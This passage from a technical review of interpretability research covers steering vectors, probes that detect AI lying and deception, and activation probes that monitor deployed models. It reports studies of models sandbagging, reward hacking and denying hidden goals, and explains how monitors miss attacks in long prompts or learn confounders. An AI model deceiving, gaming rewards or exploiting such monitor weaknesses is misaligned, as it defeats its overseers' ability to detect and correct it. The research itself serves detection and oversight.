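If a concept's direction rotates from one context to another, choosing the vector separately for each input should work better than using a fixed vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured this rotation by finding the direction that most increased the probability of a concept's words in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles across contexts. A direction used in another context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment. If the effect is proportional to alignment, that direction would need 2.5 to 10 times the strength to have the same effect as in its original context, and strong steering tends to make text incoherent. With the alignment that remains, a fixed vector could still have some effect in many contexts.

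Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, separated rotation across contexts from differences between training prompts. For each concept, they used five pairs of contrasting instructions on each of 100 questions. If the five pairs give similar directions within a question but different directions across questions, the concept's direction changes with context. Robertson and colleagues call this granularity. Concepts with more granularity needed more attempts to steer well (a correlation of 0.44), and their best results were worse (a correlation of −0.46). The second correlation means that granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best results, which leaves most of the differences between concepts unexplained.

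One way to handle rotation is to keep several vectors. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the positive and negative training activations into clusters, pairs each positive cluster with a negative one, and takes a direction from each pair. For a new input, it finds the cluster nearest to the current activation and uses that pair's direction. Another version picks the direction that best matches the activation, to disturb the input's other content less. In the example with money and health, separate clusters could supply (1, 2) and (1, −2) instead of their average. But if the input's subject is missing from the training data, the nearest cluster might supply the wrong direction.

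*MetaSteer* (2026) trains a network to produce changes that depend on the instruction and the concept. It compares the average change for each concept with the usual difference-of-means vector, but warns that a low cosine similarity between the two does not rule out some other fixed direction. Similarly, when an input-dependent method outperforms a fixed vector, the concept's direction may rotate, or the fixed vector may have been a poor estimate of a constant direction. A fairer comparison would also include a fixed vector trained on the same data to change the model's output directly. The advantage of steering along curves, described earlier, is stronger evidence that shape matters, but it concerns movement between known values.

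### What failed steering shows

A good steering vector can fail at the wrong layer or strength, so failed steering does not establish that a concept is nonlinear. Robertson and colleagues argue that researchers often mistake poorly chosen settings for a missing direction. They ran an automatic search with 50 attempts per concept, over every layer and nine strengths, and had a language model score the results. Some concepts worked over a broad range of settings, while others worked only in a narrow one. When the search was restricted to the 15 layers where training differences agreed most, it needed about 40% fewer attempts on average to come within 5% of the best score. However, concepts with high granularity reached lower best scores, which suggests that poorly chosen settings are not the only reason steering fails.

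Poor settings are a less convincing explanation for the multiple-choice datasets. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on their worst datasets and almost always found the same best layer, and the pattern of results stayed similar across different ranges of steering strength. A shortage of examples is also an unlikely cause. In most datasets, Braun found that a vector from 150 examples had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500, and the steering tests used 250. The vectors were therefore stable estimates of the average difference, though that average may have been the wrong quantity to estimate. A dataset may also combine several behaviours that the model represents separately, and each of those representations could still be linear.

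Braun applied linear discriminant analysis to the same activations and found that it completely separated positive from negative examples, even in a dataset with poor steering. This is weak evidence of a linear code because, as with the medical probes, there were few examples for the number of dimensions. Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 examples used for fitting, and each had 4,096 dimensions.

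*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives the clearest case of a concept that can be read from a model's activations but not steered. A linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in early layers did not change the answer. Billa predicted steering success with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which token scores highest. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Adding a vector from "London" towards "Paris" at layer 22 made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in Paris, but adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

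Billa describes a concept as nonlinearly encoded when an MLP can recover the answer but the logit lens cannot. This result does not establish nonlinear encoding, because the logit lens tests only the directions that the model's output step uses, and a trained linear probe may succeed along others. The failures in early layers are better evidence that the model does not use the probe's direction there to choose its answer.

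Nadaf found many cases where the logit lens would have given the wrong prediction about steering. For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88 in the best case, while the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens for only 5.6% of prompts at its best layer. Steering worked best at early layers, where Billa's vectors had no effect. This is probably because the two kinds of vector affect the model differently. Billa's push it towards a particular answer, so they work best near the output. Nadaf's function vectors seem to act more like an instruction to name the capital, which later layers still have to carry out.

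Successful steering is also limited evidence that a concept is linearly encoded. Nadaf found 10 combinations of task and model where steering worked but the logit lens could not find the answer. An MLP probe recovered it in five of these, and nothing Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five. These results don't show that the vectors work through a nonlinear code, because the probes tested for the answer, such as "Paris", while the vectors may have carried the task, which could have its own linear direction.

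Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction for the concept. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors to make a model treat a codename, such as "City 12345", as the real thing, such as London. In early layers, subtracting the codename's activation from the real name's also gave a vector that worked. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference vector, and fairly low cosine similarity with one another when training started from different random values. If a vector works, the model responds to that direction in the contexts tested, but other directions may work just as well there and have different effects in other contexts.

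## Lie and deception detectors on kinds of lie they were not trained on

Lie detection is a hard case for extrapolation because researchers cannot yet test detectors in the situation that worries them most, where a capable model deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. Confirmed examples are rare or absent, so researchers train detectors on staged lies, often produced by instructing a model to be dishonest, and hope the detectors extrapolate.

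### Whether staged lies are lies

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn that two kinds of deception may have little in common inside a model: instinctive deception, like an opossum playing dead, and deception meant to change what someone believes, like a poker player's bluff. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the first kind. A detector that catches one kind could miss the other.

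Staged scenarios can also be too obviously fictional. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it described the agent's posture and steady voice as a novelist would, which suggests that it was writing fiction and not trying to deceive anyone. Other prompts may change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it may have believed it.

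Many researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for lies, meaning statements the model believes are false. They still have to work out what the model believes, and their labels can be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked the labels in one setting of Liars' Bench, a large benchmark of lies told by open-weight models. A model trained to answer every request disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Even a perfect detector might not get a perfect score on such data.

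### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known linear probe for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. The last five tokens are left out, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction rather than on whether the statement turns out to be true.

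They then tested the probe on more realistic scenarios. In one, the model acts as a trading bot that receives an inside tip, may trade on it against company policy, and then has to explain the trade to its boss. In another, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on some tasks. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the AUROCs on these tests were above 0.96. Cooney and colleagues say the original paper also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

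The second figure depended on an apparent error. The researchers meant to set the threshold so that the detector flagged only 1% of ordinary chat replies. The detector scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole replies, detection on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop means the new threshold was higher, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary replies. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

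Natarajan and colleagues found much weaker transfer with the same method on Gemma 2 9B. The probe's average AUROC across ten datasets was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince someone of a false identity, but 0.374 on MASK questions about well-known facts. Linear probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The labels were therefore linearly decodable in almost every dataset, but mostly not along the direction that the instructions had produced.

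Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions, set by the choice of prompt pair, explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. A prompt pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the well-known facts from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best such pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but choosing those pairs required the test labels. The pair that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721.

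Changing the topic seems to matter less. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three topics used the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise that template.

### Scores below 0.5

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest replies above lies, much as some truth probes ranked negated statements backwards. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, but someone using the probe in a new setting would need labelled examples from that setting to know to reverse them.

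Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found such reversals in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their training examples included outright fabrications, and they tested on four settings from Liars' Bench, where the model claims a false identity, denies knowing the user's gender, picks a wrong answer to a question that could help someone build a weapon, or denies having hazardous knowledge.

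The table gives AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first two probes read the reply. The other two are linear and read the activation after the researchers asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?" and filled in "No" as its answer.

| Setting | Linear, on reply | Quadratic, on reply | Linear, after question | Linear, after question, trained on this setting |
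|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| User's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last two columns differ only in the training data. A linear probe can detect all four kinds of lie after the question, but training it on other kinds of lie doesn't find the right direction. The quadratic probe, which can combine pairs of features, did no better on average. In Gemma-2-27B, it scored slightly higher than the linear probe, at about 0.56 against 0.50, and sparse autoencoder features made little difference.

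The first probe's four scores average 0.46, close to what guessing would give, but it works well on false identities and ranks denials of knowledge almost exactly backwards. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to fabrications. However, a confounder could produce the same result even if the model encodes both kinds of lie the same way. A fabrication adds claims, whereas a denial withholds them, so a probe that partly detects confident claims would score the denials as honest. Their probes trained on lies of omission did best on the denials, which fits this explanation.

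### Restricting a linear probe to part of the activation

If the information is linearly decodable but the probe has found the wrong direction, removing misleading parts of the activation should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained probes on 231 replies from the Roleplaying dataset, in which the model has a chance to lie in a simple scenario, and tested them on the insider-trading and sandbagging datasets.

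They first found the principal components of the Roleplaying activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and used each activation's positions along these as the probe's inputs.

Yoo and Skapars then used a greedy search to look for a subset of components that transferred well. Starting with no components, the search repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain. The probe's weights were always trained on Roleplaying, so the test-domain labels determined only which components the probe could use. The search selected about 8 to 15 components, and the resulting probe was evaluated on test-domain examples held out from the search.

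| Probe | Reporting an insider trade | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

In a third test, where the model has to confirm an earlier lie about the trade, the full-activation probe already reached 0.874, which left less room for improvement.

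Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small part of the activation supports transfer and that the ordinary probe relies on other parts. The last row of the table shows that the first 100 components contain enough linear information to detect sandbagging, so the original probe failed because it did not read out information that was present. The greedy result is weaker evidence that the datasets share a deception direction, because a search over 100 components with test labels can succeed partly by luck.

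Suppose that 30 of the components each separate sandbagging from honest replies by 0.4 standard deviations, independently of one another, and that training on Roleplaying gives them weights of equal size and random sign. About 15 of the weights will have the right sign by chance. A probe restricted to those 15 has an AUROC of 0.86, even though its training data contained nothing relevant to sandbagging. A probe with all 30 signs correct reaches 0.94. Holding out some test-domain examples doesn't remove this problem, because a sign that is right by chance is also right for the held-out examples.

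Some of the results look like this kind of luck. The searches for the two insider-trading tests selected no components in common, although both tests come from the same scenario. Across all three pairs of tests, the selected sets shared five components, and random sets of the same sizes would share about four. One component that the search chose for both the trade-reporting and sandbagging tests mainly distinguishes talk of sick leave from talk of project status. When Yoo and Skapars instead kept the components that best separated the sandbagging examples, the weights from Roleplaying gave an AUROC below 0.5, so some of those weights probably had the wrong sign. Repeating the greedy search with shuffled Roleplaying labels would show how much of the improvement comes from selection alone.

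Their second method avoids the problem because it uses no test labels. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the Roleplaying examples at both extremes, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest score given, in both runs. Several of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. With only these 19 components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 for reporting a trade, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging. The remaining 81 components did worse than these 19 on every test, and so did the 19 components along which the activations varied most.

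The large improvement in the first test is good evidence that lies in Roleplaying and lies about the trade share some linear features, and that the ordinary probe underweighted them. The evidence that sandbagging shares those features is much weaker. All of these results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that deception in Gemma 3 models is spread over many weak features rather than encoded in a simple linear direction. Such an encoding can still be linear, but finding the right weights for many weak features from a few hundred examples is harder than finding one strong direction. This may be why deception probes transfer poorly.

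### Fine-tuning the model as a detector

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself to report whether it had lied, rather than fitting a probe to fixed activations. This training can change the computation in many layers, so the detector is much more flexible than a probe and does not depend on a linear code.

The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings in which models lie without being trained to. Models contradicted facts they had stated correctly before, agreed with users' mistakes, underperformed at chess to avoid being shut down, and invented reasons for answers they had taken from a hint. In most settings, the researchers asked a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

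They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per type, and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the score from simply asking the models. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor combining more lie types improved transfer. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies with no fine-tuning.

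Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to read ASCII art also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their detectors had learned the surface form of each setting. They also consider explanations that would limit any detector. A model may not know that a hint determined its answer, or a persona may really change what the model believes, in which case the label is wrong.

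These scores are not directly comparable with the linear probes' scores, because the models, lies and labels differ. But like the probes, this detector scores high on familiar lies and much lower on new types. If the probes transferred poorly mainly because they are linear, this more flexible detector should have transferred much better.

### More varied training data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) got much better transfer with a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most of the falsehoods contradict something stated earlier in the transcript, so labeling them doesn't require guessing what the model believes. In most examples, the user also asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. Both kinds of reply follow both honest and dishonest first answers, much like the four-way labels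 used earlier for factual correctness.

At test time, the researchers often ask a similar question, score the activations once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and use the difference between the two scores. If the topic or style of the conversation adds the same amount to both scores, subtraction removes it, even if nobody has identified the confounder. Subtraction cannot remove the effect of a feature that affects the two answers differently.

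They tested these probes on lies that a reader could not detect from the transcript alone. In one test, models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions. Linear and nonlinear probes all scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In another, a model changed its answer to an exam question after seeing a hint, and the probe had to detect that the model did not believe the new answer.

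On the exam questions, two of the nonlinear probes consistently beat the linear one. Both read several layers and many tokens together, whereas the linear probe reads one token at each layer and averages the results. An MLP that reads the same activations as the linear probe did not consistently beat it. Reading more layers and tokens together may therefore have helped more than nonlinearity did.

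Probes have also become better at detecting lies about hidden goals, although the evidence is mixed. Cooney and colleagues trained models to have a secret, such as a habit of fabricating citations, and to deny it when asked. The probe trained on instructed dishonesty had a median AUROC of 0.91 on ordinary prompted lies and 0.75 on these denials. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest replies) fell further, from 0.85 to 0.52, so the threshold for classifying a reply as a lie was also unsuitable for the denials.

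Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a nonlinear probe on seven of these models and one of their own. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that hid its underperformance in mathematics. The models' own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the follow-up question did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

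It is unclear why varied data helped here but not in the fine-tuning experiments. Hollinsworth and colleagues had far more examples and estimate that under 1% of their labels are wrong. They also used similar follow-up questions in training and testing, so the format of the new lies partly matched the training data.

### Reading the concept or the wording

When a prompt tells a model to underperform, a probe could detect the words of the instruction, the model's plan to follow it, or both. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much probes depend on the words in three settings: sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing the text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. Probes scored 0.58 on the biased models, compared with 0.74 in the tests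 with the text left in, and 0.51 on the sandbagging models, compared with 0.89.

These losses suggest that much of the original performance came from wording. They don't show that probes can't detect silent lies, because a model trained to behave in a certain way may do so without representing lying, which would leave a probe nothing to detect. Cooney and colleagues raise the same concern about many earlier models trained to lie.

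Detectors can also pick up cues that have nothing to do with the behaviour. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that read a numerical summary of a model's text. These caught 89% of sandbagging when the examples came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because the detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

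The strongest evidence that the probe detects more than the text comes from pairs of identical replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny a hidden goal that only one model had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

They also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's persona may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users.

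The probe may detect whether the model believes its denial, or it may detect that the model has reached a subject on which it was specially trained to say no. The latter would also happen with business customers and not with free users. Training another model to truthfully deny that it promotes Bird Labs would help distinguish the two explanations, because a probe that detects lies should not flag those denials.

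## Probes that monitor deployed models

A company with millions of chatbot users cannot have people read every conversation. It could have a second language model read them, but a model as capable as the chatbot may double the computing bill. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses activations the chatbot has already computed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that one kind of probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion.

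The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight. This may also make probes more important.

Deception probes could one day serve as monitors, but companies already need to detect harmful requests from users. Realistic examples of such requests are also much easier to collect than examples of a model lying.

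### Attacks inside long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Detection is difficult because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to defend one. The paper's findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini.

They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts, using activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request for an attack came before, after or between the repositories.

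A probe scores each token, so it needs a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one score for the prompt. In the table, hⱼ is the activation at token j, n is the number of tokens, and yⱼ is the output of a small MLP applied to hⱼ. The probe learns the vectors w, q and v.

| Pooling | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Average | The sum over all tokens of w·hⱼ, divided by n |
| Moving average | The largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = ½(w·hⱼ) + ½Eⱼ₋₁ |
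| Attention | The sum of exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ), divided by the sum of exp(q·yⱼ) |
| Maximum | The largest v·yⱼ |

In an attention probe, the vector v measures how harmful a token looks, and the vector q determines how much weight that token gets. The attention and maximum probes in the study can have several heads, each with its own vectors, and add up the heads' results.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts and got these results:

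| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MLP, attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MLP trained with attention, read with maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The averaged linear probe fails almost completely on long prompts, and so does the attention probe, which has an MLP. The moving-average probe does better, although it is also linear and was trained the same way on short prompts. It differs only in how it pools at test time. The linear direction must therefore still respond to attacks in long prompts, but averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the response. Replacing attention with a maximum similarly improves detection with the MLP.

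For example, suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is −0.999 and the probe misses it. A lower threshold would hardly help, because the request moves the average by less than 0.001, and averages probably differ by much more than that between codebases. The moving average rises to almost 5 within the first ten tokens of the request, however long the prompt is.

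Attention delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the attention score is 4.96 in the short prompt but −0.90 in the long one, where the harmful tokens still get only 1.6% of the total weight.

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Real token scores are not independent, but the extra chances in long prompts are probably why the false-alarm rates in the table are so high.

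### What the nonlinear designs gain

Kramár and colleagues chose a probe for further experiments that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

They found another good design with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that missed 4.8% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. They trained both designs only on short prompts. But AlphaEvolve chose which versions to build on partly by their scores on some long prompts, so the probe's results on long prompts were not purely extrapolation from short ones.

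The overall error rate, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 2.5% for AlphaEvolve's probe, 2.6% for the windowed probe, 6.2% for the averaged linear probe and 8.6% for the linear moving-average probe. Each probe was tested at a single threshold, and the moving-average probe's was clearly too low for long prompts. A second set of results, with thresholds that allow fewer false alarms, gives a cleaner comparison. In those results, the linear moving-average probe and a version of the windowed probe both missed 4.8% of long attacks, but the linear probe had false alarms on 4.2% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the windowed probe.

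It isn't clear how much of that large advantage comes from nonlinearity. The windowed probe also has several heads and a different pooling rule, and the researchers did not test a linear probe with those design choices. They acknowledge that they tuned their training procedure for larger probes. On a set of public classification tasks, most of their linear probe's deficit came from poor training. Its median AUROC was 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear method, had 0.94 and their best nonlinear designs had about 0.975.

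An attention probe can also learn to handle long prompts if its training data include them. One trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Its overall error of 2.4% was the lowest of any probe in the study. Presumably it learned to give the few harmful tokens far more weight, which is possible because exp(q·y) can become extremely large. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe.

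Better pooling did not fix probe failures under every distribution shift. The windowed probe missed 26% of test conversations in which the user's intent became clearly malicious only after several turns. The training data contained only 41 such examples.

### High-stakes conversations

Averaging works much better when the evidence is spread throughout a conversation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's response could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical emergencies. They trained the probes only on examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six existing datasets, including medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and posts about mental health.

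The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The attention probe has no MLP, so it scores each token linearly and is nonlinear only in how it weights the tokens. It did only slightly better than a plain average over tokens, while a probe that read only the last token consistently did poorly. The best pooling rule therefore depends on where the evidence is, so a rule that works for one kind of harm may fail on another.

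A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can still miss many high-stakes conversations when few false alarms are allowed. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Performance on real traffic may be worse. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes", and the researchers removed conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous.

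The probes had also learned some confounders, even though the researchers had tried to filter out giveaway words. One probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe stopped flagging the question when the researchers deleted "emergency".

Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same task. The synthetic data was still useful when the researchers added 256 real examples to it.

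### Asking the model a question first

A probe can also do better if the prompt asks the model about the concept being probed. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They gave a version of GPT-4o a passage followed by a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token. The question changes the activation that the linear probe reads, and they suggest it does this by making the model gather the relevant evidence at that token.

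One study trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. It also tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat plain ones on new data in all four comparisons. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain ones in two of the four. The advantage of prompting was clearer for new languages than for longer conversations. The full test set had only 522 passages, so small differences are weak evidence.

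The main drawback is the extra compute, since the model has to process the conversation again with the question added. If the question comes at the end, several monitors can share the processing of the conversation and each add only a short question. Tillman and Mossing also point out that asking a deceptive model to judge its own conduct could prompt it to cover for itself, whereas a plain probe gives it no such cue.

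### Reward hacking

Companies also want to monitor their models for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a model a high score without accomplishing the intended task, such as finding the answer key to a programming test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-weight models did this in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark.

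Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference of means between simple synthetic code examples. Its researchers report that their probes generalised well beyond the training data and caught cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. If so, this is a good example of a linear direction extrapolating from synthetic data to realistic tasks.

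To check what the direction represents, they looked for web text that activated it strongly. One passage described chip makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. These passages share little with the synthetic code except the idea of gaming a test, which suggests that the direction represents something general. But they also show that the direction can respond when a model merely reads about cheating. A monitor based on it might flag an agent summarising an article about reward hacking, so the monitor's tests should include such cases.

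*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) estimates the risk of an agent's next action by combining the agent's reward-hacking activations with its uncertainty and information about the decision it faces.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a company receives a million requests, ten of which are harmful, and its probe catches nine of the ten. If the probe also flags 0.5% of harmless requests, it produces about 5,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 560 is real, even though both error rates look low.

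A small shift in scores can make this much worse. Suppose scores for harmless and harmful requests both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The error rates above then correspond to an AUROC of 0.997. Now suppose users start writing longer prompts and every score rises by 0.5. The AUROC is still 0.997, but the probe now flags 1.9% of harmless requests, or about 19,000. If every score falls by 0.5 instead, the probe raises only about 1,000 false alarms but catches 78% of harmful requests, down from 90%.

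Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the probe to miss more attacks. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight in choosing the threshold, the windowed probe's false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

False alarms are less of a problem when the behaviour being monitored is common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe similar to the Gemini ones to detect reward hacking during training, and sets its threshold at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a million harmless requests, that rate would produce 50,000 false alarms. But if half of 1,000 training attempts are hacks, the probe would raise only 25 false alarms and could correctly flag several hundred hacks.

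### Keeping a monitor accurate

A company should test a monitor on the shifts it expects in use, such as longer prompts, new languages and conversations of many turns. In tests on short prompts alone, the averaged linear probe for Gemini looked only slightly worse than the others. Long conversations need their own tests because a probe's scores can drift as a conversation develops, as the experiments on factuality showed.

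Thresholds need regular adjustment, some of which requires no labels. When only ten requests in a million are harmful, the company can set the threshold at the score that 0.5% of recent requests exceed. If a probe uses the highest score in a prompt, it would make sense to set separate thresholds for short and long prompts, since that score tends to rise with length. This method controls the number of alarms, but measuring how many attacks the probe misses requires labelled attacks from the new setting.

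If the probe's direction no longer separates harmful from harmless requests, no threshold will help, and the probe needs more varied training data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and diverse training data to generalise well. The amount of training data may also matter more than the choice between a linear probe and an MLP, as it seemed to in the comparisons on factual correctness.

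A company can also pass uncertain cases to a larger model. In the Gemini study, the probe alone classifies prompts when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, but the error estimates are uncertain enough that the true ranking could differ.

For rare harms, the company could instead have the larger model check every alarm. How well this works depends on whether the probe and the larger model make the same mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Of the probe's 5,000 false alarms, Flash would also flag about 15 if they were all ordinary short prompts, and about 700 if they were all harmless cybersecurity questions.

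The rule for choosing uncertain cases also has to work on real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues sent a larger model the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, because their probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated. This worked on test sets where half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the classes. If only ten requests in a million are harmful, requests near the median are clearly harmless, and this rule would send those to the larger model.

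Finally, any update to the monitored model changes its activations, so the company has to test the probe again, though the old probe may still work. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any examples of reward hacking written by the model. Further training made the model hack more often, and the unchanged monitor detected the hacking. This study covered only one model and one kind of behaviour. Other training can change a direction substantially, as happened to one model's truth direction after training on harmful material.

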